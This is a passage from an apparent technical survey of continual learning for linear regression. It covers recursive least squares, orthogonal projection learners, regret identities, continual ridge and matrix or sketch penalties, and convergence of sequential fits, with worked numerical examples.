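(3 − v₁ − v₂)² + 2(v₁ − 0.5)² + v₂²

The quadratic function reaches its minimum of 2.5 at (1, 1). Moving the first parameter away from this point increases the function twice as much as moving the second by the same amount. Many continual-learning methods for deep networks use a quadratic penalty of this form but replace A with a matrix that is easier to compute, which loses some accuracy.

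The same formulas follow from Bayesian inference. Suppose the labels have Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the parameters have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ²/λ in every direction. After any number of observations, the posterior is Gaussian with mean w and covariance σ²P, and it serves as the prior for the next observation. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds their logarithms, which are, up to sign and scale, the penalty and the squared error above. A sequence of Bayesian updates therefore ends at the same posterior as one update on all the data.

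The Kalman filter extends recursive least squares to parameters that change over time. It alternates between predicting how the parameters have changed and correcting that prediction with a new measurement. Pollock shows, as do Peng and Vidal, that when the parameters are constant, the prediction step has no effect and the correction step is recursive least squares.

The estimate does not depend on the Gaussian assumption, because its derivation from the two sums used no probability. Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson (2026) use this fact in *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares*. They describe uncertainty about the next label with a distribution of their choice, such as one with heavy tails, and leave the recursive least-squares update unchanged. Their estimate is the same ridge solution for any choice of distribution and any order of the data. Earlier methods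 of this kind used stochastic-gradient updates, which generally give a different estimate for each order and need a carefully chosen learning rate.

A common variant deliberately gives up equality with the pooled fit. It multiplies the old matrix A by a discount factor slightly below 1 before each update, so old observations gradually lose influence. With a factor of 0.99, an observation from 100 steps ago has a weight of about 0.37. Pollock recommends discounting when the underlying relationship changes gradually, and a rolling window when it may change suddenly.

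### What exact equality requires

The derivation does not assume that the tasks share a true parameter vector, so it holds for any data, including tasks that conflict. It does place conditions on the model and the computation.

**Fixed features.** The stored sums contain products of feature vectors, so if x is the output of a neural network that keeps training, they describe features the network no longer produces. The learner cannot recompute them without the old inputs. Shah and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with a network layer that removes the influence of a confounder, such as a patient's age in a brain-scan diagnosis. The layer regresses the network's internal features on the confounder and subtracts the part the confounder explains. Here x is the confounder, which does not change, so the Gram matrix remains valid. But y is the internal features, which change as the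 network trains, so b goes out of date. Shah and colleagues treat the old b as an estimate and report that it works reliably in practice, though the result is no longer the exact pooled fit.

A sum of squared errors is a quadratic function of the parameters w however many observations it contains, so a matrix, a vector and a number describe it completely. Logistic loss, the usual choice for classifiers, has no such summary. Its curvature at an observation is p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where p is the predicted probability, and p changes with w. A stored matrix is therefore correct only near the parameters at which the learner computed it. Several successful methods on frozen features avoid this problem by training the classifier with squared loss on 0/1 class indicators.

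**One regulariser, counted once.** The pooled ridge objective contains a single term λ‖w‖². If each task sends in its own regularised matrix Gₜ + λI and the learner adds them up, the total contains Tλ in place of λ. In the example the learner would then solve

4w₁ + w₂ = 4
w₁ + 3w₂ = 3

and end at about (0.82, 0.73). That is the pooled ridge solution for λ = 2, so the learner has solved a different problem exactly. The remedy is to add up the unregularised matrices and include λI once.

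To match pooled least squares, the learner needs full second-order memory as well as its current estimate. The learner that kept only its parameters and moved as little as possible to fit each observation ended at (2, 1), because it had no record of which directions observation 1 had determined. In *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) deliberately forgo this second-order information in a language model's short-term memory. They treat writing to the memory as online ridge regression, but take one gradient step per new item because solving the cumulative problem would be too computationally demanding.

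The memory needed for the Gram matrix grows with the square of d. The matrix has d² entries, which take up 400 MB for d = 10,000 at 32 bits per number. It is symmetric, so storing half of it is enough, and its size does not depend on the number of observations. A model with several outputs needs only one Gram matrix, plus d entries of b for each output. This is manageable for a linear layer on frozen features, but a matrix for all the weights of a billion-parameter network would have 10¹⁸ entries. In a network of L equal layers, keeping a separate matrix for each layer reduces the total by a factor of L. However, Peng and Vidal note that nobody has established mathematically how much such a layer-wise learner forgets.

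**No truncation.** A learner can save memory by keeping only the largest eigenvalues of the Gram matrix and their directions, but this breaks the equality. It removes the penalty on the discarded directions, so later tasks can move the parameters along them as if the old data had contained no information there. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm also breaks the equality whenever it forces the parameters back inside a fixed radius.

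Sequential updates need **adequate numerical precision** to match the pooled solution. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, so if x includes a constant feature of 1, its entry in the Gram matrix stops growing after about 16.8 million observations added one by one. The Gram matrix also contains squares. If the features vary 10,000 times as much in one direction as in another, its eigenvalues differ by a factor of 100 million, but a 32-bit number holds only about seven decimal digits. Peng and Vidal warn that recursive least squares is prone to numerical errors, and that the strongly unequal variation typical of pretrained features can make them worse. Using 64-bit numbers, increasing λ, and updating a factorisation of the matrix instead of its inverse all help.

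### Tasks that share a solution

With an overparameterized model, the learner can use a simpler memory when the tasks are jointly realizable, meaning that some parameter vector fits all of them perfectly. It needs to know which directions the old data constrain, but not how strongly, because it doesn't have to trade off error on the old data against error on the new data.

Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, turn this into a general definition. Their learner keeps a set of parameter vectors in place of a single one. It starts with K₀, the set of all parameter vectors, and after task t it keeps

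Kₜ = the vectors in Kₜ₋₁ with the lowest loss on task t

The main assumption is that at least one vector minimises the loss on every task. Suppose Kₜ₋₁ contains exactly the vectors that are optimal for all earlier tasks. By the assumption, at least one of them is also optimal for task t. The lowest loss on task t within Kₜ₋₁ is therefore the lowest possible, so Kₜ contains exactly the vectors that are optimal for all t tasks. By induction, the learner forgets nothing.

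Peng and colleagues also prove that Kₜ is the set of joint solutions, meaning the minimisers of the summed loss, for any positive weights on the tasks. Weighting by task and weighting by observation therefore give the same set here, although the choice changes the pooled solution when tasks conflict.

They argue that a learner cannot safely store less than the full set Kₜ or something equivalent to it. If it drops one vector after task 1, that vector may turn out to be the only solution that tasks 1 and 2 share, and the learner then cannot find it. They call the learner "ideal" because it cannot obtain the full set of minimisers for a deep network.

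In linear regression, the learner can easily store the set as one solution ŵ and a matrix K, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions in which no data so far have varied. Every vector in the set has the form ŵ + Ka, and the learner fits the new task by choosing a. After observation 1 in the running example, the set contains all vectors (1, w₂), with ŵ = (1, 0) and the single free direction (0, 1). Observation 2 requires 1 + a = 3, so a = 2 and the learner arrives at (1, 2), the joint least-squares solution. K never gains columns, because each task can only remove free directions.

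Orthogonal gradient descent reaches the same result with gradient steps. Let Q = KKᵀ be the matrix that projects a vector onto the free directions. The learner computes the gradient for the new observation as usual, then multiplies it by Q:

w_new = w + γ Q x (y − xᵀw)

The product xᵢᵀQ is zero for every old feature vector xᵢ, so the step leaves every old prediction unchanged for any step size γ. Peng and Vidal show that γ = 1/(xᵀQx) fits the new observation in one step. In the example, Q = diag(0, 1), so Qx = (0, 1) and xᵀQx = 1. The residual at (1, 0) is 2, so the step leads to (1, 2). The learner that ended at (2, 1) also fitted observation 2, and did so with the shortest possible move, but it moved along (1, 1) and changed its prediction for observation 1 from 1 to 2.

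If many parameter vectors still fit all the data at the end of the sequence, the procedure finds the one with the smallest norm, provided the learner starts at zero. Each step then adds a combination of feature vectors the learner has already received, so the parameters stay in the span of those vectors. The minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit in that span.

Projection is a limiting case of recursive least squares. After observation 1, λP = diag(λ/(1 + λ), 1). As λ approaches zero, this matrix approaches the projection Q = diag(0, 1), and the penalty for moving in a direction that old data determined grows without bound relative to the penalty for moving in a free direction.

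Such a penalty is harmful if the tasks conflict. Peng and Vidal give an example with one parameter and two observations, x = 2 with y = 4 and x = 1 with y = 1. Fitting each observation separately gives 2 and 1, while pooled least squares gives 1.8, with a total squared error of 0.8. An orthogonal learner has no free direction left after fitting the first observation, so it stays at 2, with a total squared error of 1. If the observations arrive in the other order, it stays at 1, with an error of 4.

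Noise has the same effect in higher dimensions. After d linearly independent observations, Q is zero and learning stops, so the error in the final estimate depends entirely on the noise in those d labels. Recursive least squares would keep averaging out the noise. Orthogonal updates therefore reproduce the pooled fit only when an exact common solution exists, whereas recursive least squares does so for any data.

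In a deep network, one can apply the projection to each layer, using the layer's inputs as x. Peng and Vidal prove that this preserves the network's outputs on all past training examples. However, after enough tasks, a layer's inputs often span every direction, and the layer can no longer be updated. Practical versions protect only the most important directions, which frees the others for learning but no longer guarantees that past outputs are preserved.

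### Prediction errors and the pooled optimum

A recursive least-squares learner ends with no gap on the ridge objective, but the predictions it made on the way were worse than those of the final model. An exact identity connects the two. Let wₜ₋₁ and Pₜ₋₁ be the learner's state before observation t, and sₜ = xₜᵀPₜ₋₁xₜ. Then

Σ (yₜ − xₜᵀwₜ₋₁)² / (1 + sₜ) = min over w of [ Σ (yₜ − xₜᵀw)² + λ‖w‖² ]

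The left side contains the error of each prediction made before its label arrived, divided by a factor of at least 1. The right side is the minimum of the pooled ridge objective.

In the running example, the squared error is 1 on observation 1, with a factor of 2, and 6.25 on observation 2, with a factor of 2.5. Dividing each squared error by its factor and adding the results gives 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, the value of the pooled objective at (1, 1). In the opposite order, the squared errors are 9 and 0 and the first factor is 3, so the weighted sum is again 3. The unweighted squared errors add up to 7.25 in the first order and 9 in the second.

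The penalty form leads to a short proof. Let r be the prediction error on a new observation. The learner moves by kr, which reduces the error to r/(1 + s), and the penalty for the move is r²s/(1 + s)². Together,

r²/(1 + s)² + r²s/(1 + s)² = r²/(1 + s)

Each observation therefore raises the minimum of the ridge objective by r²/(1 + s). The minimum is zero before any data arrive, so summing the increases gives the identity.

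Zhdanov and Vovk state the identity in this form in *Competing with Gaussian linear experts*, and note that an equivalent equation appears within a proof in Azoury and Warmuth (2001). Their own proof is Bayesian. If the noise is Gaussian, σ²(1 + s) is the variance of the next label given the past, so the identity scales each squared error by its expected size. In *An Identity for Kernel Ridge Regression*, Zhdanov and Kalnishkan (2011) remark that a probabilistic argument here yields a result for every possible sequence, with no assumption about where the data come from.

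A bound on regret follows in a few steps. Suppose all labels lie between −Y and Y, and the learner replaces any prediction outside this range by the nearest limit. This clipping never increases an error, and no squared error can then exceed 4Y². Split each squared error e² into two parts:

e² = e²/(1 + s) + e² · s/(1 + s)

By the identity, the first parts sum to at most the pooled ridge optimum. The second parts sum to at most 4Y² Σ ln(1 + sₜ), because s/(1 + s) ≤ ln(1 + s).

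The determinant of A + xxᵀ is (1 + s) times the determinant of A. The product of all the factors 1 + sₜ is therefore det(I + G/λ), which in the example is 2 × 2.5 = 5. If no feature vector is longer than B, the eigenvalues of G add up to at most TB². The determinant is largest when they are all equal, so

Σ ln(1 + sₜ) = ln det(I + G/λ) ≤ d ln(1 + TB²/(λd))

Finally, the ridge optimum is at most the joint solution's squared error plus λ‖w_joint‖². Subtracting the joint solution's error from the learner's total leaves

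Regret ≤ λ‖w_joint‖² + 4Y² d ln(1 + TB²/(λd))

With d = 10 and Y = B = λ = 1, the logarithmic term is about 276 after 10,000 observations (0.028 per observation) and 461 after a million (0.0005 per observation). The bound can be loose on short sequences. For the two observations of the running example, with Y = 3 and B² = 2, the logarithmic term alone is about 79.

If the labels have no known limit, the identity still gives a weaker guarantee. Each factor is at most 1 + B²/λ, so the total squared error is at most 1 + B²/λ times the pooled ridge optimum. The running example reaches this bound exactly when observation 2 comes first, since B² = 2 gives 3 × 3 = 9.

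The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster improves the constant by including the new feature vector in the matrix before it predicts the label, which divides the ridge prediction by 1 + s. Its bound has Y² where clipped ridge regression has 4Y², and Vovk showed that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller coefficient. Clipped ridge regression's coefficient of 4 may not be the best possible, but it cannot be lower than about 2.16. Zhdanov and Kalnishkan note that the exact relation between the two algorithms' performance is unknown. A better worst-case bound does not mean a better prediction every time. On observation 2, where the label was 3, the forecaster would have predicted 0.2 and ridge predicted 0.5.

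Zhdanov and Kalnishkan extend the identity to kernel ridge regression, which fits nonlinear functions using a kernel, a function that measures the similarity between inputs. The number of features can then be infinite, so the learner stores its past examples and a matrix of their similarities, which grows with the data. The identity still holds, but the logarithmic bound may not. Their counterexample is a kernel that assigns zero similarity to any two different inputs. If no input repeats, the learner predicts zero every time, and the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of observations even though the learner has kept all its data.

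## What is lost when old data are summarised more cheaply?

Recursive least squares reproduces the pooled fit, but it must store about d² numbers, which is too many for a large network. Learners that store less keep their latest parameters and at most a rough record of what the old data determined. How much accuracy they lose depends on label noise and on how unevenly the tasks constrain different directions in parameter space.

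Zhao and colleagues calculate this loss in the setting of their pooled-error formula, where all tasks share one true vector w*, the labels have noise of variance σ², and error means the expected squared distance to w*. Task t has nₜ observations, and its covariance matrix Σₜ is its Gram matrix divided by nₜ. They assume that these matrices commute, which means they all have the same eigenvectors, so the problem splits into d separate one-dimensional problems. If γₜ is the eigenvalue of Σₜ in one of these directions, the pooled estimate's error in that direction is

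σ² / (n₁γ₁ + … + n_Tγ_T)

This tends to zero if new tasks keep informing the direction.

### Fitting each new task exactly

The learner that stores the least keeps only its current parameters and changes them as little as possible to fit each new task exactly. This is the minimum-norm learner that ended at (2, 1) in the running example. It can work well without noise, but when labels are noisy it never averages the noise out.

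The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the new task has fewer observations than parameters, and its observations are linearly independent. The learner then reaches a vector w with Xₜw = yₜ. Since yₜ = Xₜw* + εₜ, where εₜ is the noise, it follows that Xₜ(w − w*) = εₜ. The expected average square of the entries on the right is σ². On the left, it is at most γ_max‖w − w*‖², where γ_max is the largest eigenvalue of Σₜ. Therefore

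E‖w − w*‖² ≥ σ²/γ_max

This bound doesn't depend on the earlier tasks. Even a learner that had found w* exactly would lose it by fitting the next task's noise.

The actual error can be much larger than the bound. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier formula for independent Gaussian features of variance 1. With n observations per task and d > n + 1 parameters, the error settles at dσ²/(d − n − 1). For d = 200 and n = 150, that is about 4.1σ², while the lower bound is only about 0.2σ². A pooled fit to 20 such tasks has an expected error of about 0.07σ².

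### One penalty for every direction

Continual ridge regression stores the same parameters but penalises departures from them:

minimise (1/nₜ) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀw)² + λ‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²

In the running example with λ = 1, continual ridge moves to (0.5, 0) after observation 1. Observation 2 then moves both parameters by 5/6, to (4/3, 5/6). The two moves are equal because continual ridge, unlike recursive least squares, keeps no record of what observation 1 determined. The joint ridge solution is (1, 1), and the learner's excess on the pooled ridge objective is 5/18.

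An example with noise shows the cost in accuracy. Take two parameters, two tasks of 100 observations each and σ² = 1. The first task has covariance diag(1, 0.01) and the second diag(0.01, 1), so each task determines one parameter well and the other poorly. The learner fits the first task by ordinary least squares, which leaves errors of 0.01 in the first parameter and 1 in the second. Its second update averages the old estimate with the new task's own estimate, giving them weights in the ratio λ to γ. If e is the old error, the new error is

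(λ²e + γσ²/n) / (λ + γ)²

The best λ is 1 for the first parameter and 0.01 for the second. The best single value for both is 0.1, which gives a total error of 4/121, or about 0.033. The pooled fit has an error of 2/101, or about 0.020. Since the pooled error is inversely proportional to the amount of data, continual ridge has the same error as a pooled fit to about three fifths of the observations.

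Replacing 0.01 in both matrices with an ever smaller number ε raises the ratio between the two errors only to 2. For covariances of this form, diag(1, ε) and diag(ε, 1), setting λ = √(εn₁/n₂) after an ordinary least-squares fit to the first task keeps the error in each direction within twice the pooled error for all sample sizes. This follows from the error formula and the inequality (λ + γ)² ≥ λ² + γ². Zhao and colleagues state instead that the ratio has no upper limit once the sample sizes can vary too. In their proof, n₁ is of order n², n₂ of order n³ and ε of order 1/√n, and they argue that no λ suits both parameters as n grows. But λ = 0 suits both, because the second task alone then determines them almost as well as the pooled data do.

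Their conclusion does hold for other covariances. Suppose the first task has diag(1, 0.0001) and the second diag(0.01, 1), again with 100 observations each. λ must be at least about 0.1 to protect the first parameter, but at most about 0.01 to let the second task correct the second parameter. The best compromise, about 0.025, gives an error of 0.156, nearly eight times the pooled error. For diag(1, ε²) followed by diag(ε, 1), the ratio is roughly 1 + 1/√ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. The ratio rises because the ranges of λ that suit the two parameters move further apart.

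### Forgetting against learning the new task

Li and colleagues (2023) analyse two tasks and describe the same compromise as a trade-off between forgetting and intransigence. They measure excess prediction error relative to the true vector, summed over both tasks. They use forgetting in its usual sense and define intransigence as the excess error on each task just after training on it, summed over the two tasks.

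For the covariances diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 1), these definitions give the following values.

| Penalty during task 2 | Forgetting | Intransigence | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.980 | 0.040 | 1.020 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.233 | 0.032 | 0.265 |
| λ = 0.1 | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.033 |
| λ = 1 | −0.008 | 0.273 | 0.265 |
| No update allowed | 0 | 1.020 | 1.020 |
| λ = 1 for the first parameter, 0.01 for the second | −0.010 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

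Forgetting is negative in three rows because task 2 corrects the second parameter, which also improves predictions on task 1. The last row matches the pooled fit.

Without a penalty, when both tasks inform every direction, forgetting can be calculated by dividing the first task's eigenvalue by the second's in each direction, adding up the ratios, subtracting the number of directions and multiplying by σ²/n. In the example, this gives (100 + 0.01 − 2)/100 ≈ 0.98, nearly all from the first parameter. The new task's data determine that parameter only imprecisely, so training on them replaces a good estimate with a bad one. Li and colleagues use the sum of these ratios to measure how dissimilar two tasks are.

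A ridge penalty can reduce the damage without restoring the accuracy of joint training. In one construction, the error without a penalty does not shrink as n grows, while a well-chosen penalty strength λ reduces it to order n^(−2/3). Joint training achieves order 1/n. At n = 1,000, ignoring constants, the error is 0.01 with the penalty and 0.001 with joint training.

In another construction no λ helps. The covariances are diag(1, 1/n²) and diag(1/n, 1/n), with σ² = 1. Joint training has an error of 2/n. If one writes λ as c/n, continual ridge has an error of approximately

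(1 + c²) / (1 + c)²

which is never below one half, however much data there are. A small c lets the second task overwrite the first parameter, and a large c preserves a very noisy estimate of the second. Li and colleagues conjecture that a penalty with information about the curvature of the old loss would solve such problems. In this linear setting it does, since a penalty with the full Gram matrix gives the pooled fit.

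They also simulated problems with 200 parameters, whose eigenvalues in the first task were 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The second task had the same eigenvalues, but with their order partly reversed. With the first five reversed, the errors of joint training, ridge and learning without a penalty all fell at the same rate as n grew. With the first fifteen reversed, learning without a penalty failed, but ridge with the best λ still kept pace with joint training. With the next fifteen also reversed, both sequential methods did much worse than joint training.

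### A penalty that matches the old data

Zhao and colleagues replace the single λ with a matrix that can penalise each direction differently. In their setting, the best strength for a direction in task t is

λ = σ² / (nₜeₜ₋₁)

where eₜ₋₁ is the expected error before the update. The penalty is strong if the old estimate is already accurate, and weak if the new task has many observations. Substituting this value into the error formula gives

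1/eₜ = 1/eₜ₋₁ + nₜγₜ/σ²

so the information from successive tasks adds up, just as it does in a pooled fit. After T tasks the error in the direction is

σ² / (σ²/e₀ + n₁γ₁ + … + n_Tγ_T)

The learner starts at zero, so e₀ is the squared component of the true vector in this direction. The extra term σ²/e₀ makes the error slightly smaller than that of pooled least squares. It acts as a ridge penalty tuned in each direction to the size of the true vector's component. A pooled ridge fit with the same tuning would reduce the error equally, so the improvement does not come from learning in sequence.

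A real learner does not know e₀. The practical version of the method drops the term and uses the penalty matrix

Hₜ = (n₁Σ₁ + … + nₜ₋₁Σₜ₋₁) / nₜ

Multiplying the objective by nₜ gives the penalised form of recursive least squares without the initial ridge term. By the derivation in the previous section, the learner therefore reaches the pooled least-squares solution whenever that solution is unique, even if the matrices do not share eigenvectors. Zhao and colleagues need common eigenvectors only for their explicit formulas, which have one term per direction. For matrices that do not commute, they prove only that some choice of penalties keeps the error from rising from one task to the next, which is weaker than equality with the pooled fit.

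The matrix also connects the theory with elastic weight consolidation, which uses the Fisher information to estimate how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks. The Fisher information measures how sharply the data constrain the parameters, and in linear regression it is the covariance matrix, up to a factor for the noise. If all tasks are the same size, the practical method is the same as an online version of elastic weight consolidation that never discounts old tasks. If they differ in size, the theory requires weighting each task's matrix by its number of observations. In networks, elastic weight consolidation usually keeps only the diagonal of the matrix.

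Zhao and colleagues show that the penalty can be less accurate in directions where the new task's data are more informative. For example, if the old and new tasks have covariances diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 1), the ideal penalty on the second parameter is 0.01, but setting it to zero raises the total error only from 0.0198 to 0.0199.

Their simulations used 200 parameters and 20 tasks of 150 observations each, so no single task determined all the parameters. They averaged the results over 100 runs. The minimum-norm learner's error stayed nearly constant as tasks accumulated, and its performance degraded most when they raised the noise variance from 1 to 5. Continual ridge improved steadily while all tasks had the same feature distribution, though it remained worse than the matrix penalty. When they varied the distribution by giving each feature in each task a variance of 100 with probability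 1%, and 1 otherwise, continual ridge stopped improving. The matrix penalty reached the pooled error in every setting, although the sample covariance matrices did not commute.

### How strong a single penalty should be

The matrix penalty needs as much memory as recursive least squares, so the single λ remains attractive, and over a long sequence its value matters a great deal. Karpel and colleagues look for the best λ to keep fixed over T tasks. The features are independent and vary equally in every direction, and the number of observations per task is a fraction α of the number of parameters, with α at most 1. Their objective adds λd‖w − wₜ₋₁‖² to the sum of squared errors. For features of variance 1, one shared true vector and large λ, their exact error formula is approximately

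‖w*‖² exp(−2αT/λ) + σ²/(2λ)

The first term is what remains of the error from starting at zero, and a strong penalty makes it fade slowly. The second is the noise that the learner keeps absorbing from recent tasks, which a strong penalty reduces. Setting the derivative to zero gives

λ = 2αT / ln(4αT‖w*‖²/σ²)

so the best fixed strength grows as T/ln T. Karpel and colleagues prove this rate, with the same leading constant. Without label noise or differences between the tasks' true vectors, the best λ tends to zero, because there is nothing to average out.

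Take α = 0.6, T = 1,000 and ‖w*‖² = σ² = 1. The best fixed λ is about 154 and gives an error of about 0.0037, compared with 2.5 for fitting each task exactly and 0.0017 for the pooled solution. The ridge error is about 2.2 times the pooled error, and this ratio grows roughly as a quarter of ln T. Most of the remaining loss comes from keeping λ fixed. If λ is instead set to αt at task t, the same approximation gives an error of σ²/(αT), which for large T is the pooled error. Using the single number λ therefore loses little when the data inform all directions equally, unlike in the two-parameter examples.

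The theory also covers the case where each task has its own true vector, drawn at random around a common mean. The T/ln T rate still holds, but with any fixed λ the average error over all tasks eventually rises as more tasks arrive. Karpel and colleagues suggest finding the best λ on a short sequence and scaling it in proportion to T, so a value tuned on 10 tasks would be multiplied by 100 for 1,000 tasks. They ignore the logarithm because other unknown constants may matter more.

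They tested the rate on 500 images of handwritten digits, with 20% of the training labels flipped at random in each task. The best λ grew roughly as T/ln T for both a linear model and a small neural network. In a separate linear experiment, the formula's exact values were wrong until they removed the correlations between pixels.

A learner can get a similar effect without a penalty by taking only a few gradient steps on each task. Zhao and colleagues show that m steps of size s have the same effect in a given direction as a penalty of

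λ = γq / (1 − q), where q = (1 − sγ)ᵐ

In *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, Karpel and Soudry (2026) find that the best fixed step size shrinks as (ln T)/T, where T is the number of tasks, and that the resulting error is asymptotically the same as with the best ridge penalty. At this rate, the best step size for 1,000 tasks is about 3% of that for 10. The rate also held in their experiments with digit images, for both linear models and small networks.

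The equivalence between early stopping and ridge assumes features that vary equally in every direction. When they do not, early stopping can do better than ridge because the penalty it implies depends on γ. For diag(1, 0.01) followed by diag(0.01, 1), 37 steps of size 0.1 on the second task leave an error of about 0.0206, close to the pooled 0.0198 and well below the 0.033 from ridge with the best single λ. The implied penalties are about 0.27 for the first parameter and 0.02 for the second, so the penalty is stronger where the new task provides little information, as this example requires.

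### Diagonals, sketches and stored vectors

A diagonal penalty, with one strength per parameter, is a compromise between a single strength λ and a full matrix. Karpel and Soudry find that when the features again vary equally in every direction and there is one true vector, a single λ is as good as the best diagonal only if all coordinates of the true vector are equally far from the starting point. If just a few coordinates are non-zero, the best diagonal can be better by an arbitrarily large factor after a single noiseless task, because it holds the irrelevant coordinates near zero. Choosing that diagonal requires knowing in advance which coordinates matter, and the old data's Gram matrix does not provide this information.

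As a summary of old data, a diagonal omits all the correlations between features. Suppose task 1 has 100 identical observations with x = (1, 1) and y = 2, and the learner fits them with (1, 1). Task 2 has 100 observations with x = (1, 0) and y = 0. The vector (0, 2) fits both tasks perfectly. Task 1 determined only the sum of the two parameters, so the learner should lower the first and raise the second by the same amount. But the diagonal of task 1's Gram matrix is (100, 100), and the learner minimises

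100v₁² + 100(v₁ − 1)² + 100(v₂ − 1)²

It ends at (0.5, 1), with a squared error of 0.25 on every observation of both tasks, because the penalty prevented a harmless change and allowed a harmful one.

The learner could have stored the vector (10, 10) instead, which also takes two numbers. Multiplying this vector by its own transpose gives task 1's whole Gram matrix, and using that matrix as a penalty leads to (0, 2).

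Real data seldom reduce to one vector, but a learner can compress them into a few with a sketch, which is a set of random combinations of the data. CountSketch, for example, randomly assigns each row of the data matrix to one of k groups, randomly flips the signs of some rows and adds up each group. The learner can compute the k sums in a single pass, and on average their Gram matrix equals that of the original rows. For a neural network, the rows are the derivatives of its outputs with respect to the parameters. In linear models and very wide networks, a penalty built from a large enough sketch provably prevents catastrophic forgetting, whereas a poor diagonal approximation can cause such forgetting even under otherwise ideal conditions.

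In a 2026 sequel, *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization*, Li, Wu and Braverman study how many vectors are enough. They again consider two noisy linear tasks with a shared true vector, but now draw the features at random. They measure memory by k, the number of vectors that define the penalty, and find that the excess error decreases as k grows.

The lower bound uses observations with a single non-zero feature each. In task 1, k + 1 features appear equally often. In task 2, each of them appears with probability 1/n per observation, or about once in the whole dataset. A penalty built from k vectors leaves at least one direction in this (k + 1)-dimensional space unprotected. In that direction, the learner replaces an estimate based on many labels with one based on very few, and for fixed k the excess error does not vanish as n grows.

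With enough vectors, the learner performs as well as joint training. Protecting the directions in which the old covariance has an eigenvalue of at least 1/n, which corresponds to about one observation in the old dataset, is sufficient. Fewer vectors may be enough if the new task is informative. When the first task has covariance diag(1, 0.0001) and the second has diag(0.01, 1), the best single λ gives an error of 0.156. A learner that stores only the first task's leading eigenvector and eigenvalue, and leaves the second parameter free, has an error of 0.020 and practically matches the pooled fit.

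Li and colleagues also tested the method on neural networks, using pairs of digit tasks that differed in pixel order or image rotation. They computed the stored vectors by principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. This requires a lot of computation for networks, so they propose CountSketch as the practical alternative.

*Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (2025) reports that, for classifiers, penalties based on old weights save memory but often perform worse than replay. Combining the two reduces the memory that replay needs, but the results are still worse than those from training on all the data at once.

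## Does fitting one task after another converge to the joint solution?

In the running example, the learner that keeps only its current weights and fits each task exactly ended at (2, 1) instead of the joint solution (1, 2). But if the same two tasks keep recurring, its weights approach (1, 2), even though it never trains on both observations at once. In linear regression, the weights converge to the joint solution for any finite collection of jointly realizable tasks that recur in a cycle or at random. The speed of convergence depends on the tasks and their order.

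### Each fit is a projection

The weight vectors that fit a task perfectly form its solution set. In the running example, the solution set of observation 1 is the line w₁ = 1, and that of observation 2 is the line w₁ + w₂ = 3. They cross at the joint solution. Gradient descent on a task's squared error only ever adds multiples of that task's feature vectors to the weights. These vectors are perpendicular to the solution set, so training to convergence moves the weights to the nearest point of the set, their orthogonal projection onto it. For a single observation, the projection is

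w_new = w + x (y − xᵀw) / ‖x‖²

The table follows the learner as it alternates between the two observations, starting from (0, 0).

| Fit | Observation | Weights | Distance to (1, 2) | Squared error on the other observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | (2, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | (1, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
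| 6 | 2 | (1.25, 1.75) | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The lines meet at 45 degrees, so each fit after the first multiplies the distance to the joint solution by cos 45°, about 0.71, and each cycle of two fits halves it.

Evron and colleagues (2022) connect this geometry to the Kaczmarz method and the theory of alternating projections. In 1937 Stefan Kaczmarz proposed solving a system of linear equations by projecting onto the solutions of one equation at a time, which is the same procedure with one observation per task. A later version, block Kaczmarz, uses several equations at once and corresponds to tasks with several observations. The theory of alternating projections covers the more general problem of finding a point common to several sets by projecting onto each in turn. Most results in both fields bound the distance to the common point, with a rate that depends on the particular equations.

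A joint solution w* lies in every solution set, so each move is perpendicular to the line from the new weights to w*. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖wₜ − w*‖² = ‖wₜ₋₁ − w*‖² − ‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖²

The distance to w* therefore never grows, and the squared lengths of the moves add up to at most the initial squared distance. In the example, the squared lengths are 1, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. They sum to 5, the squared distance from (0, 0) to (1, 2). Several of the proofs below rely on this bound.

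### Why loss can vanish while the weights stay far away

When two solution lines meet at an angle θ, each fit multiplies the distance to the joint solution by cos θ. Halving the distance takes one cycle through both tasks at 45 degrees, about 23 cycles at 10 degrees, and about 2,275 at 1 degree. Tasks with several observations have several angles between their solution sets, and the smallest non-zero angle determines the guaranteed speed. Evron and colleagues prove that after k fits the squared distance is at most (cos²θ)^(k−1) times its initial value, and that some choice of labels reaches this bound. Because θ can be arbitrarily small, no rate of convergence is guaranteed for all data.

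The loss behaves differently because a small angle also makes the remaining error less costly. If the feature vectors have length 1 and the learner has just fitted one task, its squared error on the other is sin²θ times the squared distance to w*. With ‖w*‖ at most 1, the average loss over the two tasks is then at most

½ (cos²θ)^(k−1) sin²θ

For a given k, this expression is largest when sin²θ = 1/k. The worst angle is 45 degrees after two fits, with a loss of 0.125, and 5.7 degrees after 100 fits, with a loss of 0.0018. For large k, the worst-case loss is about 1/(2ek), whatever the data.

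The effect of similarity thus depends on how many times the tasks have been repeated. After a single pass, nearly parallel and nearly perpendicular tasks cause little forgetting, and there is none if every angle between tasks is 0 or 90 degrees. After many passes, the most similar tasks can account for most of the remaining forgetting.

The weights may also never converge to the minimum-norm joint solution. If many weight vectors fit all the tasks, the learner converges to the one nearest its starting point. If it starts from pretrained weights instead of zero, this is generally not the minimum-norm solution, even though the loss on every task tends to zero.

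### Single passes and cycles

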